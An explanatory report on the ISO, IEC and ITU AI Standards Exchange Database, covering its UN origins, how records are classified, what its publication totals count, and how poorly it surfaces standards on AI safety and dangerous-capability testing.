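# The AI Standards Exchange Database of ISO, IEC and ITU

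## What the United Nations proposed and what the standards bodies built

The AI Standards Exchange Database is a free online catalogue of standards and related technical documents on artificial intelligence. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) leads it in partnership with two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and launched the database in Geneva on 11 July 2025. Visitors can search several hundred documents that these and other organisations have published or are drafting, and follow a link from each entry to the publisher.

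The word "exchange" in the database's name comes from a broader proposal. In September 2024, experts advising the UN Secretary-General recommended a standing forum where standards bodies, companies, scientists and civil society would keep a register of AI standards, debate their quality and look for gaps. A searchable catalogue is narrower than that, though how much narrower depends on exactly what the advisers asked for and what governments and standards bodies then did with the request.

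### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, methods or definitions so that people who have never met can build, test or describe something in the same way. ISO and IEC share a stricter definition, published in the entry *standard* (2013) of Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary. Under it, the people involved must reach consensus on the document and a recognised body must approve it. Consensus takes time, and the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) describes how standards bodies deliberately keep their procedures long enough to gather contributions from many different parties. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

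Besides finished standards, the database includes technical reports, technical specifications and drafts. ISO's technical reports contain survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art in a field. They set no requirements, so a company cannot comply with one. A technical specification falls between a report and a standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use when a subject is still developing or when experts cannot yet agree on a full standard, and may later turn it into one. A draft is a text that a committee is still working on and may change or abandon.

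Five organisations supplied the database's contents at launch. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has national standards bodies as its members and covers almost every branch of industry. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same work for electrical and electronic technology, and the two write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Unlike ISO and IEC, ITU belongs to the United Nations. It dates from 1865 and has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members (ITU, 2024). ITU calls its standards "Recommendations".

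The other two are IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association with its own standards arm, and IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the technical rules computers use to communicate over the internet. ITU leads the database under the World Standards Cooperation, a standing partnership between ISO, IEC and ITU. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that collects information on AI standards, is another partner.

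### Recommendation 3

The experts behind the original idea formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its third recommendation was an "AI standards exchange" that would bring together representatives of national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and a new international scientific panel, which the report also proposed. The exchange would have three tasks:

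1. to keep a register of definitions, and of the standards that apply when someone measures or evaluates an AI system;
2. to debate and evaluate those standards, and the processes by which standards bodies produce them;
3. to identify gaps that call for new standards.

Even the first of these asks for more than a list of titles, since the register was to hold definitions as well.

The advisers first noted that ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE had together adopted three AI-related standards by 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Most of these addressed specific technical questions, and the advisers saw no common language across them. Widely used terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definitions or methods of measurement, and computer scientists and social scientists often meant different things by the same word. Little connected the standards that served narrow technical purposes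 with those meant to incorporate broad ethical principles. The advisers also found few agreed standards on AI's energy consumption, and they complained that standards bodies did not build human rights into their procedures.

In October 2024, a few months after the period the count covers, ITU said it had published more than 100 AI standards and had over 150 under development. That is hard to reconcile with a total of 117 for four organisations unless the two counts used different definitions of "AI standard", which is the problem the total was meant to illustrate.

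Businesses the advisers consulted, including small firms in developing countries, complained that inconsistent standards made cross-border trade more expensive. The advisers proposed that the UN serve as a "clearing house", a central point where existing bodies could compare their standards and work towards global ones, rather than add another set. They conceded that even this might look ambitious, but cited the negotiations on a global minimum tax as evidence that states can sometimes agree on difficult issues.

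They also said that a proposed AI office within the UN would support the exchange. The scientific panel would help the exchange with technical questions, and a separate policy dialogue among governments would help with moral, legal and political ones. ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE could jointly lead a first summit on AI standards, with a follow-up every year, and UN agencies for human rights, labour and culture should take part alongside the OECD and the World Trade Organization. The exchange would contribute to training for countries with little expertise of their own, and could share tools that organisations use to check their own compliance.

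This plan includes a catalogue as a means of developing a common language. The advisers thought that collecting and distributing information on AI standards, in cooperation with efforts such as the AI Standards Hub, would help people from different standards bodies agree on common terms.

For the time being, the plan limited the UN to providing a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards, with a register attached. If safety standards later became formal enough, an international agency might use them as a basis for monitoring and verification.

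### What governments agreed to

The advisers could only make recommendations. Governments set out their own position that same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact is part of *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024.

ITU traces the database to this agreement. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU's report on the 2025 events, incorrectly states that paragraphs 58, 59 and 60 of the Compact "proposed the establishment of an AI Standards Exchange" for sharing information about AI standards. None of the three adopted paragraphs, which are on ITU's own website, contains the word "exchange" or proposes a forum, a register or a search for gaps. In paragraph 58, the member states call on standards bodies to collaborate to promote interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability,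 sustainability and human rights. In paragraph 59, they promise to promote AI systems that respect linguistic and cultural diversity. In paragraph 60, they encourage international partnerships for training and for access to models, data and computing power.

Four drafts of the United Nations' Global Digital Compact from the spring and summer of 2024 show how diplomats rewrote the passage on AI standards, and none of them mentions a standards exchange. The *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, from April, called on standards bodies to collaborate to harmonise AI standards. *Global Digital Compact Rev.1* (2024), from May, dropped the reference to harmonising and added that the collaboration should build on work by ITU. By 26 June, the second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) named the World Standards Cooperation as one of the channels for the collaboration. *GDC Rev 3* (2024),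 dated 11 July, removed the reference to the World Standards Cooperation.

The July draft went to governments under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as accepted if nobody objects before a deadline. Some governments did object, according to Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, so the text could still change. It seems unlikely that a later draft added an exchange that was then dropped before September, because the adopted paragraph 58 repeats the July wording almost word for word.

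In the April and May drafts, the negotiators wanted the future scientific panel to support common AI definitions and taxonomies. This was close to one of the three tasks in Recommendation 3, the register of definitions, but by the end of June it had also been removed. The adopted Compact kept other parts of the advisers' scheme, including a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. In paragraph 63 the member states refer by name to the advisory body's proposal for a global fund, but they make no such reference to its proposal for standards.

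ITU has probably confused two UN documents that appeared within weeks of each other. An earlier joint press release by ISO, IEC and ITU, which the trade magazine The Auditor reprinted as *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024), credited the Compact with a call for more collaboration and the advisory body with the call for a summit. The database's web page, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, makes a milder claim than the 2025 report, that the Compact "reinforced" the project. This is fair, since paragraph 58 is a request to collaborate and standards bodies that build a joint catalogue are collaborating. Which document proposed the exchange matters because a proposal in the Compact would have had the assent of the UN's member states, who could have measured the database against it, whereas the actual proposal had only the authority of an expert group.

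### From New Delhi to Geneva

The database was first announced publicly in New Delhi in October 2024, during a fortnight of standards meetings. These began with a symposium on 14 October and included the first International AI Standards Summit that week. ITU's World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets the direction of ITU's standards work every four years, ran until 24 October. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardization bureau, announced in *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (2024) that the three organisations were developing "an AI standards database". He called it a key priority for the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill. These first announcements did not include "exchange" in the project's name, and they linked it to the UN through a senior official's wish for it.

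The summit itself responded more directly to the advisers, who had asked for such a meeting every year. The three bodies held the second one in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), the organisers expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries and issued a joint statement on AI at the summit. IEEE, which the advisers had wanted as a joint leader, was not an organiser of either summit.

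ITU also cites its own assembly's *Resolution 101* (2024), on AI in telecommunications, as support for the database, but the resolution offers weaker support than the citation suggests. The delegates told ITU's expert groups to go on applying AI to networks and to keep the related Recommendations up to date. They told the director of the standardization bureau to help members share information, but only about ITU's own work on AI in telecommunications, and chiefly for the benefit of developing countries. The resolution acknowledges that many other bodies write AI standards and includes a general instruction to look for opportunities to cooperate with others. A public database covering the output of rival organisations fits fairly easily under that instruction, but the delegates did not ask for one. They also did not mention the Global Digital Compact, then a month old, though they recalled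 two earlier General Assembly resolutions on AI.

The work still went quickly. Bilel Jamoussi, Onoe's deputy, said at the launch that the organisations had started on the database together at the October assembly, and called it "a real fast-track operation". Nine months is short for standards bodies. He presented the result on the morning of 11 July 2025 at the AI for Good Global Summit, ITU's annual AI conference, before a panel that included Gill and the heads of ISO, IEC and IEEE. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) contains a transcript. Jamoussi put a code on the screen for the audience to scan, declared the database live and had a colleague search it for standards on AI in health. In the trade press, Hersey (2025) reported the same day in *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* that companies could now search the major standards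 there.

By then the word "exchange" had two more meanings. The whole day of standards sessions at the Geneva summit was titled "International AI Standards Exchange". According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the programme included the panel, keynote speeches and a round table on governance, as well as thirteen workshops, held from 8 to 11 July, on subjects from farming to the testing of AI systems. The launch of the database was one item on that programme. But IEEE (2025), in its announcement of the same date, used the same name for the database itself, which it described as a centralised repository.

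In an official document, the phrase can therefore refer to the permanent forum that the UN's advisers recommended in 2024, the conference day in July 2025, or the database that opened that day. The conference day was closest to the forum in that people from different organisations met in person to discuss standards, but it lasted only one day. The database is permanent, but a narrower group is in charge of it. Jamoussi told the Geneva audience that the standards bodies supplying its contents would form a steering committee. He did not mention seats for technology companies, civil society or the scientific panel, all of which the advisers had wanted to include in the forum.

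## How a standard is recorded, classified and found

Each record in the database describes one publication. One example is an IEEE standard on AI in health, the kind ITU searched for when it demonstrated the database at the launch. Someone at IEEE had to enter the standard and decide how to label it before anyone could find it there.

### Who writes the record

A standards body that wants to join fills in an online form on the database's website, as ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions* explains. It can use the same form to submit details of a publication.

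Bodies that already contribute do more of the recording themselves. According to ITU's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) about the database, part of which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Tools* on the day of the launch, each body appoints a "focal point", a contact person who gathers the details from the committees that wrote the documents. ITU gives this person access to the database to add records and keep them up to date. For the health standard, then, IEEE's own contact writes the description, chooses the labels and updates the record when the standard changes.

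It is sensible for each organisation to classify its own publications, since IEEE, for example, knows its standards better than ITU does. But similar standards can end up under different labels. If IEEE's contact files a standard for software that reads X-rays under health, and ISO's contact files a similar one under medical equipment, a visitor who selects one label will miss the other standard. Neither the FAQ passages that Price reproduced nor ITU's report on the 2025 events names anyone responsible for comparing labels across organisations or checking them independently.

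Joint standards could also end up with duplicate records. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), an account of its AI work for its governing Council, mentions JPEG AI, an image-compression system that ITU is developing with ISO and IEC. A joint text from these organisations usually has one number from ITU and another from ISO and IEC, so more than one focal point would have a reason to enter it. ITU does not explain in the FAQ passages or the 2025 report whether such a text should have one record or two, or who would merge duplicates.

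### What a record contains

The details in a record are metadata, that is, information about a document as opposed to its text. ITU divides them into three groups:

| Group | Main fields |
|---|---|
| General information | title, standards body, technical committee, abstract, type of publication, date, status, web address |
| AI use | industry vertical, human-AI activity, application area, description of a use case with a link |
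| Other attributes | whether the publication is open source, link to a code repository, and a field called "standard/publication" |

ITU does not explain the last of these fields. Two of its three lists end with "etc.", so a record may contain more fields than those listed.

The general information consists of standard catalogue details. Under "type", the focal point chooses among international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and other publications. The status field shows whether a document is in force or still a draft. A draft international standard presumably has the same type as a finished one, so visitors who filter only by type could easily mistake a draft for a standard that companies can already follow.

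The AI use group is more unusual. It includes the industry vertical, which is the economic sector a standard applies to, such as health or transport, and the human-AI activity, which is the human activity that the AI system automates. For example, one of ITU's expert groups works on machine-learning models that estimate the quality of speech on a telephone line, which people can also do by listening to recordings and rating them. A standard for these models would have telecommunications as its vertical and judging sound quality as its human-AI activity, though the database may word the activity differently.

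Having both an industry label and an activity label should help people find standards from outside their own industry. Software that looks for tumours in mammograms belongs to health, and software that looks for faulty welds belongs to manufacturing, but both automate the inspection of images. An engineer in a car factory searching by activity could find a method for testing medical software and adapt it. The activity label is less useful for standards that define AI vocabulary or set out how a company should organise its AI work, because they are not about automating any particular activity.

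### The search for health standards

According to Digital Watch's transcript of the launch, Jamoussi pointed out the filters for international standards and human-AI activity during the health search. He and a colleague then opened the results from IEEE, which were three standards.

The three results were only those from IEEE. Jamoussi did not say how many came from ISO, IEC or ITU, and the filters may have removed some of IEEE's as well. On the same day, IEEE (2025) announced that its portfolio of more than 100 AI-related standards was in the database. Either IEEE had written very little about health, or some relevant standards had labels and descriptions that this search did not match. To find out which, someone would have to compile an independent list of IEEE's health standards and compare it with the results.

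The demonstration showed that a visitor can search the publications of several organisations at once and then narrow the results to one organisation. Without the database, the visitor would have to know which bodies write standards on AI in health and search each one's website.

### Links instead of texts

Each record in the database links to a web page where the visitor can download the document or learn how to obtain it, which may mean buying it. ITU does not store the publications in the database. Jamoussi told the audience that they could click on a standard "and have access to it", which overstates the access for many standards.

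ITU and IETF generally let anyone download their finished standards for free. ISO, IEC and IEEE sell most of theirs, though IEEE gives some away, including several on the ethics of AI. The link in a standard's database entry may therefore lead to the full text or to an online shop, and a small company that needs several ISO standards usually still has to pay for each. Drafts may be unavailable even to people willing to pay, because committees often circulate them only among members.

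Storing links also limits what people can search for. If the database contains only the title, abstract and labels, a keyword search cannot find a term that appears only in the body of a standard. A visitor with a narrow technical question may have to guess which general words the focal point used in the abstract.

The limitation matters most for definitions. The database is fairly close to the register of standards that the UN's advisers proposed, but they also wanted the register to include definitions, and none of the fields that ITU lists is for these. Someone who wants to compare how ISO and IEEE define a term can use the database to find documents that are likely to define it, but must then open, and perhaps buy, both documents.

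### What the totals count

The UN's advisers counted 117 AI standards in June 2024. The database opened in July 2025 with more than 700 publications, and in June 2026 ITU gave the total on its web page as more than 870. The advisers and ITU were counting different things, so these figures don't show that standards bodies increased their output sevenfold in two years.

The advisers' figure comes from a chart in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which counts adopted standards and mentions drafts separately. The total rose by 43 in 2023, from 58 to 101, the largest annual increase shown. If ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE had kept up that pace, they would have had about 160 adopted standards when the database opened, which leaves more than 500 of its 700 publications unexplained.

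Drafts probably account for a large share. By its own count, ITU had more AI standards under development than published in October 2024. ITU does not split the database's total into published standards and drafts, but if other bodies had a similar proportion, the records would include several hundred drafts. The database also includes technical reports, papers and guides, as well as publications from IETF, which the advisers did not count.

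The total is a poor measure of progress because it includes drafts. It can go up as soon as a committee starts a new project, even if the committee later abandons the work. Finishing a standard that the database already lists as a draft changes its status but not the total.

Organisations also differ in what they regard as an AI standard. The chart seems to credit ITU with 79 of the 117 standards, ISO and IEC with 29, and IEEE with 9. A year later, IEEE had more than 100 for the database. It is unlikely to have finished over ninety AI standards in a year, so it must have included drafts, taken a broader view of what relates to AI, or both. ITU's own figures are just as hard to reconcile with the chart. According to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), one ITU expert group, which works on multimedia, had published more than 150 AI-related Recommendations by November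 2025, more than the advisers had found in all four organisations together.

ITU announces the database's total without a breakdown by organisation, but separate statements allow a rough estimate. ITU's slides from November 2025 list more than 400 of its own AI standards and technical reports, including those under development, and give the database's total as more than 700 (ITU, 2025). If the database included all of ITU's items, more than half of its records came from ITU, which runs it. IEEE's portfolio adds about 100, which leaves roughly 200 for ISO, IEC and IETF. These are rounded figures from different months, and ITU may not have entered everything it counts.

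The table below shows how the total then grew. The list of contributors in the last row comes from *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe's (2026) account of that year's summit.

| Date | Publications in the database | Contributors named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | more than 700 | IEC, ISO, ITU, IEEE, IETF | ITU |
| December 2025 | over 700 | ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE | ITU |
| March 2026 | over 800 | ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE | ITU |
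| June 2026 | more than 870 | IEC, ISO, ITU and "other" bodies | ITU |
| July 2026 | no total given | ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE, IETF, ETSI, TTA | Onoe |

IETF probably remained a contributor throughout, and ITU seems to have omitted it from two short summaries. The two newly named contributors are ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and TTA, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association. TTA is the first national body among the named contributors, which gives the "national standards" category an obvious use. ETSI works mainly at the European level, but there is no category for regional standards, so its focal point has to choose a different one.

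The new contributors may explain part of the increase of about 170 publications since the launch, but ITU has not said when either joined or how many records each supplied. New work at ITU does not seem to explain the increase between December and March, when the database's total went from over 700 to over 800 but ITU's count of its own AI publications stayed at over 470. Either other bodies supplied most of the new records, or ITU entered documents that it had already counted elsewhere. ITU called these publications "AI standards" in December and "AI standards and related publications" in March.

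### News, training and oversight

ITU lists three components on the database's page: the searchable catalogue, a news service and training. The news service carries announcements of new AI standards, examples of their use and blog posts. ITU describes the training as access to courses on AI standards from standards bodies and other providers.

At the launch, Jamoussi said that training would follow in 2026. In June 2026 the web page had separate sections for the catalogue and the news, but mentioned training only in its list of components, so it is unclear whether visitors could take any courses by then. Jamoussi had also named "networking" as a component without explaining what it would involve, and it was no longer on the page. Of everything he listed, networking sounded closest to the forum that the UN's advisers had in mind.

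The steering committee that Jamoussi promised at the launch is called the Coordination Committee in other ITU documents. According to ITU's report on the 2025 events, its members are to oversee the database's governance, content updates and choice of metadata fields, and to keep contributions coming in. The FAQ that Price reproduced says the committee is also responsible for the taxonomy, the system of categories under which focal points classify publications. The committee would therefore be the natural place to settle whether two organisations mean the same thing by a label, and what to do about joint standards that appear twice. But its members would be the organisations whose records it oversees, so it would not provide an outside check.

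ITU's public documents do not make clear whether the committee has ever met. In July 2025 ITU wrote in the FAQ that it "is establishing" the committee. In January 2026 the database came up at a meeting of ITU's standardization advisory group, where members review how ITU's standards work is run. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan* (2026) lists a paper from the standardization bureau on the database "and its governance", one of 26 items for a three-hour opening session. ITU invited delegates to note the paper, not to take a decision. ITU therefore had something to report about governance by then, but the agenda mentions neither a committee meeting nor an agreed taxonomy.

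## What the database offers on AI safety

The labels ITU describes for the database do not include safety or any type of risk. "Safety" could be one of the values under application area, but neither the database's web page nor the FAQ passages Price reproduced list those values. ITU gives no count of safety-related records, and one cannot be estimated from the overall total.

The AI Standards Hub, the British partner in the database, labels each standard in its own catalogue with a topic, such as bias, explainability or privacy. It lists the application area separately, which covers technologies such as computer vision and robotics. A visitor worried about bias can search by that topic without knowing which industry or committee produced the relevant standard. In ITU's database, the same visitor has to rely mainly on keywords.

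Keyword search is a poor way to find AI safety standards in the database. In June 2026 ISO listed more than 90 documents and projects under SC 42, its joint AI committee with IEC. Only four had "safety" in their titles, and all four concern functional safety, the engineering of protective functions such as emergency stops. The titles of SC 42's standards on managing AI risks and on testing neural networks don't include the word, so a search for "safety" will find them only if it appears in their abstracts.

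The same search may also return standards on AI that protects people from dangers other than AI itself. ITU's *Vertical Industry & Knowledge Engineering*, a list of some of its AI standards, includes one on software that watches drivers for signs of fatigue. Such software can make roads safer, but the standard is about how well it detects tired drivers, not about limiting harm from the AI system.

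### What the UN's advisers wanted safety standards to cover

The United Nations report that proposed the exchange devotes a page, Box 10, to safety standards. It describes AI safety as understanding what advanced models can do, adopting standards for safe design and deployment, and evaluating the systems and their wider effects. According to the report, past AI standards mainly specified how engineers should build and operate a system. It calls for a "socio-technical" approach, which also takes account of the people who use a system and the society around it. For safety, this means checking that a system is reliable and that people can interpret its behaviour, and assessing risks to rights, public safety and national and international security.

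The advisers regard safety as dependent on context and want people from different cultures to help write the standards. However, they also want national AI safety institutes to harmonise their approaches, so that a system can meet the same high benchmarks in every country. They hope wide participation will produce shared definitions, but it could equally show that countries disagree about which risks are acceptable.

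Box 10 is a useful point of comparison, even though it mentions no individual standard, because the bodies that contribute to the database have written a lot about safe design and deployment but very little about what advanced models can do.

### Safety standards from the contributing bodies

ISO, IEC, IEEE and ETSI have all published safety-related standards on AI, and all four contribute to the database. It therefore probably has a record for each document in the table, but the focal points decide what to enter, so some may be missing. IEEE has given the clearest assurance by announcing that the database includes its AI portfolio. Visitors can check for any other document by searching for its number.

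| Document | Subject | Status (ISO/IEC drafts as of June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | functional safety | technical report, published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | functional safety | committee drafts |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | robustness of neural networks | published |
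| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 | robustness, statistical methods | draft, vote closed |
| IEEE 7001 | transparency | published, 2021 edition |
| IEEE 7009 | fail-safe design | published, 2024 edition |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | baseline security for AI | published |

To comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must set up, maintain and keep improving a management system for AI, according to ISO/IEC's summary (2023). This involves assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and checking that staff follow the procedures. Auditors can certify the system. A certificate is evidence about how a company runs its AI work, but a certified company could still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.

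"Risk" means different things in different standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards. Under ISO 31000, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the effect may be good or bad. Under Guide 51, it is the probability and severity of harm. A delayed product launch is a risk only under ISO 31000, so someone who searches the database for "risk" may find documents that are mostly about protecting a business.

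Functional safety is closer to the everyday meaning of "safety". According to its short scope statement (ISO/IEC, 2024), the technical report on functional safety covers three situations. An AI system may perform the protective function itself, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand. A conventional device may guard equipment that an AI system controls, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far a robot arm can swing. Or engineers may use AI to design a protective function. Because the document is a technical report, it sets no requirements.

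SC 42 is now writing a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes the first part as requirements for the same three situations, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The other two parts contain guidance and worked examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the examples in April 2026, and by June all three parts had reached the same stage.

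The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about robustness, the ability of a neural network to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change. Part 1 is an overview, and part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. An engineer might take a photograph of a road sign, specify a range of brightness, and use a program to prove that the network reads the sign correctly at every level in that range. If the network fails, the program may find an image that causes the error. Part 3, the draft, covers statistical methods. Engineers test a sample of inputs and estimate how often the network fails. Both approaches suit a network with a limited set of right answers. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, because engineers must first decide which changes to a question should leave the answer unchanged.

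IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A care robot might reach a high level for investigators because it keeps detailed logs, but a low one for users because it cannot explain its actions to them. IEEE 7009 contains methods for designing systems that enter a safe state when something breaks, and for testing how well they do so. ETSI's baseline security requirements cover an AI system from design to retirement, and include threats such as an attacker tampering with the training data.

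Many of ITU's own entries are about function or performance. They include standards for grading the intelligence of automated customer service, for systems that find scratches on a production line, and for machine vision in warehouses. These standards can help buyers compare products. An accurate scratch detector may also prevent accidents if the buyer uses it to inspect brake parts.

### A regulator looks for a test

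A regulator might want a standard for testing whether a general-purpose AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

The database's special labels are little help, because such a model belongs to no single industry and automates no single human activity. Selecting "health" might find standards on medical software but exclude a general document on testing. The regulator would do better to leave these labels alone and try keywords. The titles in ISO's list show what each search could find from SC 42, provided the records exist:

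| Search term | Matching titles | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| testing | four parts of ISO/IEC TS 42119 | one published, one awaiting final approval, two newly registered |
| red teaming | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | newly registered |
| generative AI | five, including guidance on risks | none finished |
| capabilities | ISO/IEC 42102, on describing AI methods and capabilities | draft out for a vote |
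| general-purpose | none | |
| dangerous | none | |

The closest match is a project on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. The project is newly registered and has no draft for outsiders to comment on, so the regulator would find little more than a title. The published part of the series is an overview of testing AI systems, which applies general software-testing methods to AI. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that follows SC 42, dates the UK edition to November 2025. The overview would help the regulator plan and document a test but not choose what to test for.

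The regulator might also look at drafts from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST is preparing a "zero draft", an early text for standards bodies to develop further, on how to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. This is different from testing for a dangerous ability. A chatbot could meet all of its design requirements and still be able to give advice on weapons, which developers do not usually design chatbots to do. The test would find that ability only if the requirements ruled it out.

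The regulator needs a list of dangerous capabilities, a method for bringing them out in a test, and a threshold at which the developer must act. Companies' own safety policies cover parts of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, and METR had added references to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to a Californian law, Senate Bill 53.

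An outside regulator also needs access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded access levels, defined by how much outside testers can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. The levels correspond to requirements in the European code. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's guidance to general-purpose models, to help manage the risks that tests uncover.

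These documents are more useful to the regulator than anything in SC 42's list. But ITU invites standards bodies to contribute to the database, and these documents come from companies, researchers and public authorities. A regulator who searched only the database could conclude that nobody had worked on the problem.

### Why the standard does not exist yet

This is partly because the science is unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers asked in the wrong way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that results depend heavily on the prompts and examples testers choose, which makes it hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.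 If a committee made one test the standard now, a company could pass it and present the result as proof of safety.

This is a good argument against a standard pass mark, but a weaker one against having any standard. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) found no protocol covering several aspects of safety that evaluators applied consistently across leading models. Organisations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts, and score answers and report results differently. Standards bodies could require testers to disclose these choices without first deciding which are best. Regulators could then at least tell whether two companies had run comparable tests.

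Existing standards are also becoming outdated. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems, which perform a limited range of tasks. Committees largely developed these standards before general-purpose systems emerged. The team sorted the open problems in managing advanced AI risks into three types: scientists disagree, new practices conflict with established risk management, or organisations fail to apply methods that experts already accept. New standards would help most with the second type. They cannot settle scientific disagreements, and organisations that ignore accepted methods may also ignore a new standard.

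Ziosi and colleagues found these problems by reviewing the literature on each stage of risk management. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) is a similar exercise that compares risk management standards with companies' safety policies to find gaps and conflicts. The UN's advisers wanted the exchange to find gaps in this way, which depends on reading the documents, because in a catalogue risk management looks like a subject that standards bodies have already covered.

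A combined catalogue can also keep readers from mistaking a gap in one organisation's output for a gap in the whole field. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (April 2025), an analysis of ISO's AI standards, recommended that ISO create a standard for protecting AI systems against hostile attacks. ETSI published the first version of its baseline security requirements the same month. ETSI now contributes to the database, so a search there for AI security could turn up its work alongside ISO's.

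Standards bodies are working on several of the missing subjects. In June 2026 SC 42 had a committee draft on the risks of generative AI, a standard on human oversight awaiting final approval, and a registered project on what to include in AI incident reports. In November 2026 a Chinese official said that China was leading work on 29 basic AI standards at ISO and IEC, in areas that include data governance and "安全可信" (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The phrase can mean "safe and trustworthy" or "secure and trustworthy", so it is unclear how many of the 29 are about safety in the narrower sense.

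Timing is the main difficulty. Better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months, according to the Singapore research agenda, while an international standard commonly takes two or three years. The red-teaming project may take less time because it is a technical specification, but it had barely begun by June.

### Adequate, adopted or followed

A record in the database is good evidence that a document exists and that a standards body backs it. Whether the document is adequate depends on what it is used for. For example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes risk to the organisation, which ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to manage, from risk to people outside it, which the European Union's AI Act is meant to reduce. European committees are therefore drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286. A newer ISO/IEC standard on assessing an AI system's impact, 42005, comes closer to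 the Act's aims because it covers effects on individuals and society.

SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2026 as a national edition of a European standard. This adoption does not resolve the mismatch with the AI Act, because the text still has the same purpose. BSI lists its 2023 edition of 42001 as withdrawn since March 2026, probably because the European edition replaced it, while ISO still lists the international standard as published. If national bodies such as BSI joined the database, visitors could find essentially the same document marked "withdrawn" in one record and "in force" in another.

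Authorities can also rely on a standard without formally adopting it. According to 付, a senior figure at a Chinese standards institute said EU bodies had accepted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard, as an important reference for assessing compliance. China led the standard's development, so he had an interest in saying this, and 付 does not name the bodies. A regulator would want to verify this claim, but ITU describes no field where a focal point could record who uses a standard.

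Compliance is the hardest of these to establish because someone has to examine the organisation or product. Standards bodies have separate arrangements for this. SC 42 has published requirements for the auditors who certify organisations under 42001, and IEEE's CertifAIEd programme evaluates AI systems for transparency, accountability and bias.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the written safety policies of twelve companies that build the most advanced AI models. The 65 criteria come from risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the policies fell short of them. The scores don't show whether the companies kept their promises, because the researchers assessed only the written policies.

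## Whom the database is meant to serve and how it was received

ITU offers the database mainly to people who write standards, people who make rules for AI, and people who build AI systems or use them in business.

### What the standards bodies promised

The database should help standards bodies avoid duplicating work. For example, a committee planning a standard for AI that detects crop disease could search for other organisations' drafts, find a similar project and join it instead of starting its own. Records of drafts matter most here, because once two committees have published similar standards it is too late to save the effort. ITU says the database will help standards bodies coordinate. In Digital Watch's transcript of the launch, Onoe argues that AI involves too many technologies for any single organisation to cover, so standards bodies must complement one another.

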